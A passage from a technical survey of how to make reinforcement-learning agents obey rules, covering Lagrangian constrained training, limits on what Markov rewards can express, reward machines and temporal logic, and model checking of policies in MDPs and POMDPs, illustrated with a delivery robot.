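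Wagner and colleagues drop the multiplier. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available nearby, and the rest of the change can go towards reward. They prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost in a finite MDP if a zero-cost policy exists. The version for neural networks is guaranteed only to improve when the steps are sufficiently small. Restricting which actions the agent may take is a more direct way to protect every run.

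### Constrained training in practice

Roy and colleagues, whose grid search found no good weights for three rules, gave the same kind of game character up to five rules and used multipliers to set the weights. Every cost is again either 1 or 0 on each step, so a designer can state each limit as a rate without running experiments. They added two limits to those for the marker, lava and energy, allowing the agent to be off the ground at most 40% of the time and over the speed limit at most 1% of the time. The agent's state also included its running rate for each rule in the current episode, which is a form of accumulated cost.

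A multiplier keeps growing for as long as the agent fails to find a compliant behaviour, and large multipliers can ruin training. To show this, Roy and colleagues forbade an agent to touch the ground, then relaxed the rule after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's performance collapsed and didn't recover. They fixed this by scaling the multipliers and the main reward's weight to always add up to 1.

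The other problem was that an agent given all five rules learned to obey them and did nothing else. It could reach its goal under each rule alone, but once it had learned to comply by staying inactive, it could hardly change its behaviour without breaking a rule. Roy and colleagues therefore added a sixth constraint that required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. When the agent falls short, the multiplier for this constraint rises and gives the main reward more weight. With this constraint, the agent met all five limits and did the task within 10 million steps. The method also worked with four rules in a much larger world, where it needed up to 50 million steps.

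That compares well with roughly a billion steps of grid search. The curves supporting the claim average five training runs, each tested on ten episodes at a time, so they show that the method complies on average. They give little information about how often a single episode breaks a limit of 1%.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, go further by removing the main reward. Their robot has six telescopic legs and must stand up from an arbitrary pose. The task is defined entirely by constraints on its final pose, final tilt, joint speed, falling and body contact with the floor, so the multipliers are the only weights. Agents trained on five hand-written rewards failed to reach the upright pose, but an agent trained on just the pose and falling constraints succeeded. All five rewards used the same penalty for a fall, so this wasn't a thorough search over weights,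 and Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that a good reward is impossible.

The agent with all the constraints finished almost level, and its peak joint speed averaged about 1.7 radians per second, under the limit of 2. Its body touched the floor 0.6% of the time, above the limit of zero. The multipliers for contact, joint speed and pose were still rising late in training, as expected for constraints that were not fully met. On the real robot, the agent stood up from all 19 starting poses tested. The choice of learner mattered a good deal, since PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used primal-dual method, failed to learn the task.

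Results on shared benchmarks are less favourable. The best known benchmark is Safety Gymnasium, in which simulated robots incur cost by entering hazards, typically with a limit of 25 per episode. As *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, its limits apply to expected total cost, so an agent can pass while exceeding the limit in many episodes. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports how often episodes exceed the limit on a related benchmark, Bullet Safety-Gym, where a simulated car has to reach a target. Across 1,200 test episodes with six agents trained by PPO-Lagrangian, 20.8% exceeded the limit, and most of those (13.2% of all episodes) exceeded four times the limit. The average cost was 36.1, so if the limit was 25, as it was elsewhere in that paper, the agents also failed on average.

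The experimenters switched off the randomness in the agents' actions for that test, which may have affected the result. This is common practice, but a constrained policy may need its randomness to comply. After its corridor is cleared, the delivery robot complies by taking the corridor on 4 trips in 7. If it always took the corridor, its more likely route, its collision rate would rise from 5% to 8%.

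Other comparisons report similar problems and link them to swings in the multipliers. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the algorithms tested struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated around the limit. *RECREG* (2026) compares a Lagrangian method with two kinds of shield, components that block or replace an agent's unsafe actions. The Lagrangian agents earned more reward than the shielded ones but committed more violations, which the paper tentatively attributes to fluctuating penalties.

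Adapting the multiplier helps. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adjust to new tasks without retraining. In all five environments, a smaller share of episodes went over budget with a multiplier than without one. Agents with an adaptive multiplier still went over budget in 13.7% of episodes when steering a simple robot to a goal, and in 18.4% when controlling a four-legged one. A competing method went over in 35.6% of episodes with the four-legged robot, but its average excess across all episodes was the same, about 2.2 units, because it exceeded the budget by about 6 units each time, compared with about 12 for the adaptive agents. An owner more concerned about large violations than frequent ones might well choose the competing method.

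## Are there preferences that no reward function can express?

In the monitoring problem, the designer could only set the weights in a fixed formula, and no choice of weights singled out the policy that divided its time as required. A designer with more freedom could choose a separate reward for every combination of state and action. Researchers call any such reward function Markov, meaning that it depends on the agent's current state and action but not on how the agent got there. Even Markov reward functions cannot express some ordinary preferences.

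### When a reward expresses a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to an agent. They define what a reward must achieve for each of three forms of task. They consider only deterministic policies and measure a policy's value by its expected discounted reward from the starting state.

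| The task is | A reward expresses it if |
|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Every acceptable policy has the highest possible value and every other policy has a lower one |
| An ordering of policies | The policies' values follow the same order |
| An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length | The trajectories' discounted total rewards follow the same order |

The orderings can be partial, so the designer may leave some pairs unranked.

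A reward function can fail to express a preference even when there are only two states and two actions. Suppose the delivery robot makes one round every morning and one every afternoon, and takes either the corridor or the long route each time. It has four deterministic policies, and its owner accepts all of them except the one that uses the corridor on both rounds.

The robot alternates between morning and afternoon whatever it does, so a policy's value is a morning part plus an afternoon part. Let $m_C$ and $m_L$ be the morning parts for the corridor and the long route, and $n_C$ and $n_L$ the afternoon parts. The three acceptable policies must tie:

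$$m_L + n_L = m_L + n_C = m_C + n_L.$$

Therefore $n_L = n_C$ and $m_L = m_C$. The forbidden policy earns $m_C + n_C$, which is the same amount, so it is optimal too.

Abel and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, called range, which allows acceptable policies to differ in value as long as each one has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. A reward of 1 for each trip by the long route and 0 for each trip through the corridor meets this criterion. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the robot earns 10 for always taking the long route, 5.26 for taking it only in the mornings, 4.74 for taking it only in the afternoons, and 0 for never taking it, which is the forbidden policy. But a robot that maximises this reward takes the long route every time, although its owner would have accepted one trip a day through the corridor.

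The weaker criterion doesn't always help. Suppose the corridor has a fire door that the robot must check exactly once a day, in the morning or the afternoon. The two acceptable policies are worth $m_C + n_L$ and $m_L + n_C$, and the two unacceptable ones are worth $m_C + n_C$ and $m_L + n_L$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both unacceptable ones.

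### A test for whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that, in some environment, no Markov reward can express. Some of these tasks remain inexpressible even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Some of their counterexamples are harmless. For example, no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, but those policies always behave the same way.

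A designer can check whether a suitable reward function exists for a given task. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for that pair times the expected discounted number of visits to it. Once the visits are known, the claim that one policy has a higher value than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. When the task is given as a set of acceptable policies, an algorithm computes the visits for each of them and for every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It then finds the rewards that give the acceptable policies equal value and put them ahead of the others by the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward function exists.

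The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the reward must be free to take any real value, because the problem is NP-hard when only a finite set of reward values is allowed. The algorithm also needs the exact transition probabilities, which designers who use reinforcement learning usually don't have.

Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their requirements at random, so these figures don't show how often a real requirement fails the test.

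### Which preferences are out of reach

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact condition for when some reward can make every policy in a set optimal and all others worse. There must be a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains every policy that keeps to the lists, including policies that choose at random among the permitted actions.

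The instruction "always go in the same direction" fails this condition. On an open grid, it lets an agent choose any of the four directions and stick to it, so each square's list must contain all four. But then an agent that goes north in one square and east in the next also follows the lists, even though it breaks the instruction. The fire door example fails for the same reason. The condition also rules out any reward for which playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is the only optimal policy.

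Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly. They argue that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training may produce. They show that Markov rewards cannot meet this standard for most tasks of three kinds.

A single reward can rank policies in the same way as an objective made from several rewards only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. This excludes strict priorities, maximising the worst of several scores, and maximising one score subject to a limit on another, apart from degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. For example, using the corridor more often makes the robot's trips faster but increases its collision rate, which has a 5% limit. Its owner wants the score to rise with corridor use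 until the rate reaches 5%, because faster trips are better while the robot complies, and then to fall, because fewer collisions matter more above the limit. A weighted sum of time and collisions changes at a constant rate as corridor use increases, so it can't rise and then fall.

A risk-averse person may prefer a reliable 5 units of reward to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function such as the square root to the total, which gives 2.24 for the safe option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a function across all conceivable trajectories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two rewards rank all these trajectories alike, their totals can differ only by a positive scaling factor and a constant. Intuitively, a gamble's appeal depends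 on how much reward the agent has already collected, but a Markov reward does not take this into account. There may be exceptions in particular environments where few trajectories can occur.

**Modal tasks** concern what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer who knows the building can list every place with no way back and penalise the agent for entering any of them, but a different building needs a different list. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

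Algorithms can still learn many of these tasks. Constrained methods try to meet a limit without reducing it to a fixed weight, and other algorithms handle strict priorities and risk. For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate sketch, but did not implement, an agent that separately learns how well it could carry out a side task, such as returning to the start, and uses that estimate in its reward.

### Using several rewards

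A designer can also use several Markov rewards and set a minimum for each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy feasible if it meets all the minimums, and the policy doesn't have to maximise anything.

This solves the fire-door problem for the four deterministic policies. Each trip through the corridor earns 1 in one reward and −1 in the other, and the minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of trips must be between 2 and 8. That number is 0 for a robot that never checks the door, 4.74 or 5.26 for one that checks it once a day, and 10 for one that checks it twice a day. Only the two acceptable policies, which check the door once a day, meet both minimums.

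Miura proves that such rewards and minimums exist for every set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same expected visits as an unacceptable one. In the space of expected visits, each deterministic policy is a corner of the region the agent can reach, so a hyperplane can separate any unacceptable policy from all the acceptable ones. One reward per unacceptable policy is therefore always enough. This upper bound can be very large, since an environment with ten states and four actions has about a million deterministic policies. Miura doesn't provide an algorithm for finding the rewards.

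The theorem also doesn't extend to random policies. A robot that tosses a coin before each round makes 5 discounted corridor trips on average, so it meets both minimums. But on a quarter of days it never checks the door, and on another quarter it checks twice. Its expected visits are exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, so it meets any minimum that both of them meet, and adding more rewards of this kind can't exclude it.

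### Adding memory

The main reply to these results is that the state leaves out something the preference depends on. If the robot's state also records whether it used the corridor this morning, a reward of 1 each afternoon for making the opposite choice expresses the fire-door rule exactly and excludes the coin-tossing robot. Similarly, an agent that remembers its first direction can receive a penalty for any change, and one that remembers its running total can be averse to risk.

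Designers can use linear temporal logic (LTL) to decide systematically what the agent should remember. An LTL formula is a statement about a whole sequence of time steps. It combines facts that are true or false at each step, using "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators. $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step", $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually", $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", and $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\phi$ means that $\phi$ eventually becomes true and $\psi$ stays true until then.

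Suppose the robot must visit A, where it collects a parcel, before it visits B, where it delivers it. With $a$ for "the robot is at A" and $b$ for "the robot is at B", the rule is

$$(\neg b \;\mathsf{U}\; a) \wedge \mathsf{F}\, b.$$

The robot stays away from B until it reaches A, and it eventually reaches B. A small automaton, a machine that moves between a few stages as it reads what happens, can keep track of this:

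| Current stage | Robot reaches A | Robot reaches B | Robot is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Collected | Failed | Start |
| Collected | Collected | Done | Collected |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The designer then runs the automaton alongside the environment, so that the agent's state consists of its location and its stage. Both the reward and the agent's policy must depend on the stage. If the robot starts midway between A and B, it must first go one way and later return through the same spot in the opposite direction, which no deterministic policy based on location alone can do.

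A reward machine is an automaton of this kind with a reward for each transition. The reward depends on history, but it is Markov in the enlarged state, so ordinary learning algorithms can use it. A designer might give a reward of 1 for moving from "Start" to "Collected" and another 1 for moving from "Collected" to "Done". The robot can make each move only once, so it can't keep getting reward by staying at A, as it could if it were rewarded for being there.

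Rewarding progress can still lead the robot to choose the wrong plan. Suppose the rule is to visit A and then B, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each stage. One plan always reaches A but gets from there to B only half the time. Another reaches A 70% of the time and then always reaches B. Their expected rewards are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so the robot chooses the first plan, even though it obeys the rule less often. The reward for the first stage is a weight like any other. Giving a reward of 1 only for completion avoids the problem, because the expected undiscounted total is then the probability that the robot obeys the rule.

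### Why discounting breaks the translation

Most learning algorithms discount future rewards, however, which can make a robot prefer a fast route that usually fails, even if it is rewarded only for completing the task. Suppose a safe route always completes the task after 200 steps, and a risky one takes 10 steps but succeeds 20% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route has an expected return of $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$ and the risky one $0.2 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.18$, so the robot takes the risky route. A discount factor of 0.999 would fix this case, but the robot would again choose the risky route if the safe one took 2,000 steps.

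Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no choice of rewards avoids this problem in general. They study the requirement to eventually reach a goal, in an environment whose states are known but whose transition probabilities are not. For any reward machine and any discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that is optimal for the reward reaches the goal less often than another policy. The proof doesn't limit the machine's memory, so remembering the entire history wouldn't help. They note that the same argument works for safety requirements, which forbid the agent from ever entering certain states.

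Long-run average reward works better. If the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the agent reaches the goal, the long-run average equals the probability of reaching it. For a safety requirement, the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step until the first violation. The parcel rule can also be translated exactly, with a reward of 1 on every step in the "Done" stage.

But average reward cannot express some other rules, such as "return to the charger infinitely often". A finite machine that assigns reward based only on whether the robot is at the charger must give a higher average reward for always being there than for never being there. If the robot keeps returning forever but extremely rarely, its average reward can be almost as low as if it never visited. A policy with a 99% chance of always staying at the charger and a 1% chance of never visiting it can therefore have a higher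 average reward than one that is certain to keep returning at very long intervals, although only the second always obeys the rule. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for a particular environment's states and actions could do better.

### What an agent can learn about an unlimited future

A different difficulty remains even if the agent directly maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an algorithm can be probably approximately correct (PAC). With probability at least $1-\delta$, such an algorithm produces a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must grow at most polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

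They prove that this is possible for every environment only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. To see why, imagine that an agent has two available actions and must eventually reach A. One action leads to A with a small probability $p$, the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent has seen one of these rare events, it can only guess which action is which. To get the right answer with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both versions of the environment, it needs at least

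$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For 90% confidence, this is about 160 when $p$ is 0.01 and about 16,000 when $p$ is 0.0001. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no fixed number is always enough. Yang and colleagues also tested existing LTL learning algorithms and found that they needed more and more samples as $p$ fell.

The parcel rule isn't finitary, because the robot may reach A after any number of steps, so the theorem applies to it. Adding a deadline makes it finitary, and an algorithm with a PAC guarantee exists for "visit A before B, and finish within 200 steps". A delivery company would probably want the deadline anyway. The theorem concerns only guarantees that hold in every environment, so an algorithm may still learn the original rule well in a particular building.

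Another way to get around the theorem is to give the algorithm more information about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give it a number they call the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time, $T$. An agent that follows a fixed policy eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Whichever policy it follows, the agent has visited every state in such a group twice within $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. A run of that length is therefore a reliable guide to what happens afterwards.

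The algorithm builds a model of the environment. To encourage exploration, it assumes that any action it has tried too few times leads to success. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for $T$ steps, updates the model and repeats. It stops when everything the policy can reach has been tried enough times. With high probability, the final policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and the number of samples is polynomial in a set of quantities that includes $T$.

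An engineer who doesn't know $T$ can bound it using the smallest non-zero transition probability, but the bound may be too large to be useful. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is more than 700 billion steps. The true recurrence time may be far shorter, but the engineer would need other evidence to believe that.

To avoid setting a reward for each stage by hand, *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton to rank pairs of trajectories. In one version, the ranking depends mainly on how many stages the agent completed in the right order, and then on how close it came to the next one. An algorithm learns a reward from these rankings, as it might from a person's comparisons. Alinejad and colleagues report that their agents learned effective policies in grid worlds and continuous environments, often outperforming agents trained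 with reward machines or other methods based on temporal logic.

They also prove that the learned policy is near-optimal for the true objective, assuming consistent rankings, enough exploration and a reward model that can express the objective. The last assumption is a strong one for a rule without a deadline, given what Alur and colleagues proved about discounted rewards. Another limitation is that rankings can show that a finished delivery is better than a collected parcel, and a collected parcel better than nothing, but not by how much. The choice between the 50% plan and the 70% plan depended on the size of those differences.

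### What this means for someone with a rule to enforce

An owner usually needs only one policy that obeys the rule, so it often doesn't matter that no reward function can express the rule itself. Skalse and Abate point out that any deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward, such as one that gives 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. The owner of the fire door can reward the corridor in the morning and the long route in the afternoon, and the robot will check the door once a day. But the owner can't let the robot choose the time of day unless its state includes a memory. This approach also requires the owner to know a compliant policy in advance, which is rarely the case when a problem calls for a planner.

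The theorems matter more when one reward has to work in several environments. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment without having one that works in all of them. The theorems also matter when an algorithm infers the reward from a person's comparisons. If no Markov reward fits the person's preferences, the algorithm still returns one, and more comparisons won't fix the mismatch.

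In either case, the designer can add memory to the state or impose a limit as a constraint, and both are often easier than searching for a cleverer reward. Writing the rule as a formula also lets the owner check the finished policy against it, whatever reward the agent was trained on. Alur and colleagues mention this as a reason for using logic.

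## When can compliance be proved from a model of the environment?

If a rule is written as a formula, model checking can be used to calculate the probability that an agent following a finished policy will ever break it, however long the agent runs. This requires a model of the environment, such as a Markov decision process (MDP) with known transition probabilities.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

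An MDP leaves the choice of action open. A policy $\pi$ fixes an action $\pi(s)$ in every state $s$, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, call this the induced Markov chain. Its transition probabilities in state $s$ are those of the action $\pi(s)$ in the MDP.

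Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a crowded lobby without straying into a staff-only area. Under its policy, on each step it is still crossing with probability 0.90, reaches the far side with probability 0.08 and strays with probability 0.02. The owner accepts at most a 25% chance of straying per crossing. Let $p$ be the chance that a robot in the lobby ever strays. If it is still crossing after one step, its chance is $p$ again, so

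$$p = 0.90\,p + 0.08 \cdot 0 + 0.02 \cdot 1, \qquad p = \frac{0.02}{0.10} = 20\%.$$

The policy therefore complies. A larger chain has one equation of this kind for each state:

$$p_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\; p_{s'}.$$

*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) sets $p_s$, the probability of getting from state $s$ to a state the agent must avoid, to 1 in the states to be avoided and 0 in every state that cannot lead to one. A search of the chain's graph has to find the states with value 0 before anyone solves the equations, because the equations alone may not determine their values. For example, a robot that has finished stays where it is, so the equation for its state would be $p = p$, which is true of any number.

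Rules about sequences of events can be checked with the same equations on a larger chain. If the state includes the parcel rule's automaton, the equations give the probability of reaching the "Done" stage. They also handle "return to the charger infinitely often", which long-run average reward could not express. The robot obeys that rule exactly when the group of states it ends up in for good includes the charger, so the equations again give the probability of reaching certain states.

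A user describes the environment in a modelling language and writes the requirement as a formula, such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state is less than 0.1". A model checker such as Storm then builds the chain and solves it automatically. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how a tool called COOL-MC does this for learned policies. The tool starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The chain therefore contains only states the policy can reach, which may be a small part of the whole model. *COOL-MC* (2026) uses the tool to verify policies for maintaining a network of bridges.

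### Small errors in the model

Suppose the robot's true chance of straying is 0.03 per step, so that it continues with probability 0.89. The chance that it ever strays is then 0.03/0.11, or about 27%, so the policy breaks the 25% limit despite its valid proof of compliance. An error of one percentage point per step changes this probability by about seven points because a crossing takes about ten steps and the risk accumulates at each one.

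One remedy is to prove the requirement for a range of probabilities. If the chance of finishing stays at 0.08 and the chance of straying is $v$, the robot eventually strays with probability $v/(v + 0.08)$. That probability is at most 23.8% for every $v$ between 0.015 and 0.025, so the policy complies throughout that range. It stops complying when $v$ exceeds 0.0267.

In a larger model, one unknown number may affect many transitions. For example, a higher chance of wheel slip might make one part of a route more dangerous and another part safer. Jansen and colleagues describe a method called parameter lifting, in which an opponent picks the lowest or highest possible value separately in each state. Choosing between these values is like choosing an action, so the uncertain chain becomes an ordinary MDP, and a model checker can compute the worst case. In one of their examples, the worst case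 is 47/60 and the limit is 48/60, so the requirement holds for every value in the range.

If the worst case breaks the limit, the check is inconclusive, because the opponent may have given the same wheel two different chances of slipping. The tool then splits the range into smaller pieces and checks each one. Jansen and colleagues report that this works very well when such dependencies matter little or when there are few unknowns, up to about 15. With more unknowns, there tend to be too many pieces to manage.

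A range makes the proof less fragile, but someone still has to justify the range, usually from recorded trips. The model's structure can also be wrong. If the lobby has a second staff-only area that the model leaves out, no range for $v$ accounts for it.

### Checking a policy is easier than finding one

So far we have assumed that the policy is given. An owner may instead want to know whether any compliant policy exists, which can be much harder to determine. The difficulty depends mostly on whether the agent can see the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only observations, which may be noisy or incomplete, and its policy may use everything the agent has observed.

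| Setting | Checking a given policy | Deciding whether a compliant policy exists |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the state | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| POMDP, policy with a fixed number of memory states, no limit on steps | Polynomial time | At least as hard as any problem in NP |
| POMDP, any policy, a finite number of steps | Depends on how the policy is written down | PSPACE-complete |
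| POMDP, any policy, no limit on steps | No method works for every policy | Undecidable |

When the agent sees the state, model checkers can compute the highest and lowest probability of compliance that any policy achieves. If the highest is too low, no policy can meet the requirement in this environment, so the owner can stop retraining. If the lowest is high enough, every policy meets the requirement. Computing these probabilities for each state also helps determine which actions the agent can safely be allowed to take.

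Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy for an MDP is P-complete. A computer can therefore solve the problem in time polynomial in the size of the model, but probably can't speed it up much by working on parts of it in parallel. The size of the model is often the main obstacle. If a building has 20 doors that can each be open or shut, the doors alone multiply the number of states by about a million.

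Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a POMDP that runs for a finite number of steps. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and an efficient algorithm for its hardest problems is even less likely than one for NP-complete problems. The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. With two possible observations per step, there are about a billion histories after 30 steps, and the policy may need a different action for each. If the agent receives no observations at all, the policy is just a list of actions, and the problem is only NP-complete. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent probably can't carry out an optimal policy with a polynomial amount of time and memory.

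Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 1999 for the question of whether some policy's success exceeds a given threshold. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that their result covers all the main ways of measuring success. A planner may well find a compliant policy for a particular building's POMDP, but no planner can be guaranteed both to find one whenever it exists and to report correctly when none does.

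These results concern finding a policy. Checking a given policy is easy only if it has a suitable form. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers POMDPs that run for a finite number of steps under policies with short descriptions. Computing the expected reward of such a policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. This is because a policy with a short description can still respond differently to every possible history. With no limit on steps or memory, a policy could be any computer program, and checking it would include deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

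### Policies with limited memory

The usual way to keep checking manageable is to limit what the agent can remember. A finite-state controller has a fixed set of memory states, such as "the corridor looked clear" and "the corridor looked blocked". It chooses an action from its memory state and the latest observation, then updates its memory. The environment's state and the controller's memory together contain everything that affects what happens next, so the pairs form a Markov chain:

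$$P(s', m' \mid s, m) = \sum_{o,\,a} O(o \mid s)\; \sigma(a, m' \mid m, o)\; T(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $O$ is the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$, $\sigma$ is the probability that the controller takes action $a$ and changes its memory from $m$ to $m'$, and $T$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. An environment with 10,000 states and a controller with five memory states give a chain of at most 50,000 states, which a model checker can solve the same way it solved the lobby. Although the robot can't see which state it is in, the person checking it doesn't need to know, because the equations cover all the possibilities.

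Finding a good controller of this kind is still hard. Jansen and colleagues explain that deciding whether some randomised controller meets a probability threshold is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many unknowns has a real root. The problem is complete for the complexity class ETR, which lies between NP and PSPACE. This completeness result assumes that the designer fixes the amount of memory in advance and that the threshold is "at least" or "at most". For strict thresholds ("more than" or "less than"), *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that the problem is NP-hard. Deciding whether policies can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired is NP-complete, according to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024).

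Checking a controller takes less computation than finding one, so a natural strategy is to guess a controller and check it. *AI Safety via Formal Verification* (Jansen, 2020) presents a version in which a neural network guesses the controller. First, an algorithm solves the easier problem in which the agent sees the state, and uses the solution to generate example sequences of observations and actions. A recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) learns to imitate these examples. Software then extracts a finite controller from the network, and a model checker tests it. If the controller fails, the checker identifies the decisions that most often lead to violations, solving a small optimisation problem improves those decisions, and the network trains on the improved behaviour.

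The quality of the network's guesses affects how long the method takes and whether it succeeds, but not whether a successful check is valid. Jansen reports that the method handled larger problems than other solvers, although its policies were not optimal. If the checker keeps rejecting controllers, the owner can't tell whether the requirement is impossible to meet or the network's guesses are poor.

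Heck and colleagues' method, SMPMC, can sometimes determine whether any policy of a required form meets a goal. It builds a policy one choice at a time and checks it before it is complete. In their running example, a beetle on a grid must reach a target and must always go in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Suppose the solver has tried north on yellow tiles, south on red and west on blue, but has not yet chosen a direction for green. The model checker lets the beetle go in any direction on each green tile separately, which can only help it, and finds that it still can't be sure of reaching the target. It also finds that the beetle never gets to a red tile, so the direction chosen for red doesn't matter. The solver can therefore discard all 16 policies that go north on yellow and west on blue. If it eventually discards every policy, it has proved that none of the required form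 meets the goal.

SMPMC solved 262 of 372 test problems within a limit of 30 minutes each, including 75 that none of the other tested tools could solve. Some of the models had over a million states. The hardest category required a policy that works in several possible environments and fits in a small decision tree. SMPMC solved 77 of the 112 problems in that category, while the only alternative solved 24. Many of those models had more than 20,000 states.

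Such a proof can depend on a flaw in how the agent moves, as one of the policies shows. An agent must collect four rocks on a 6-by-6 grid without knowing where they are. SMPMC found a five-node decision tree that succeeds for every possible placement, although an earlier algorithm had failed to find any such policy. In this model, the agent slips to the left of its intended direction 10% of the time, and the tree relies on these slips to carry the agent in a spiral that eventually covers the whole grid. If better wheels stopped the slipping, the agent could go round the same loop forever and leave rocks uncollected. The proof covers every rock placement, as Heck and colleagues required, but it assumes that the agent slips as modelled.

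More memory can also improve a policy. Jansen and colleagues describe a satellite that can switch between 36 trajectories and must avoid collisions with probability 0.995. Without memory, the model had about 6,000 states, and a solver found a policy in about 20 seconds. With the largest memory they tried, the model had 288,000 states and the solver took about five minutes, but the average trajectory was about half as long.

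### Bounds for policies that use the whole belief

Some tasks need more than a few memory states. For these, the agent can instead keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it may be in, and update it after each observation. The belief state contains everything in the history that matters for planning, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so it is impossible to write an equation for each.

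Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compute upper and lower bounds instead. They combine the POMDP with an automaton for the requirement and find the success states, from which the agent satisfies the requirement with probability 1. If reaching a success state earns an undiscounted reward of 1, the highest expected reward equals the highest probability of compliance. The SARSOP planner approximates that value from a sample of the beliefs the agent is likely to reach.

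The lower bound comes from particular plans. Suppose a person is on either the left or the right of a hall. One plan succeeds with probability 0.98 if the person is on the left and 0.60 if they are on the right, and another succeeds with probability 0.80 in both cases. If the robot is 70% sure that the person is on the left, the first plan succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.866, which is higher than 0.80. The robot could follow this plan, so the best possible probability is at least 0.866. An upper bound comes from making the problem easier, for instance by assuming that the robot will see the true state after its next step.

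In one test, a drone had to reach a corner of a 7-by-7 grid without a ground agent detecting it. The SARSOP algorithm found a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.94 and showed that no policy exceeds about 0.96. This policy provably complies if the owner requires 0.93, but no policy can comply if the owner requires 0.97. A requirement of 0.95 remains undecided until further computation narrows the gap between the two bounds.

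The planner spent three and a half hours on the drone's model, which had 2,402 states, and ran out of memory before it reached the precision that Bouton and colleagues wanted. It took only 87 seconds on a larger model, with 12,545 states, in which a rover had to bring back a good rock and never pick up a bad one, and the bounds were less than 0.001 apart. The rover problem was easier because the rover knows where it is and is unsure only about the quality of a few rocks, whereas the ground agent could be almost anywhere outside the drone's view.

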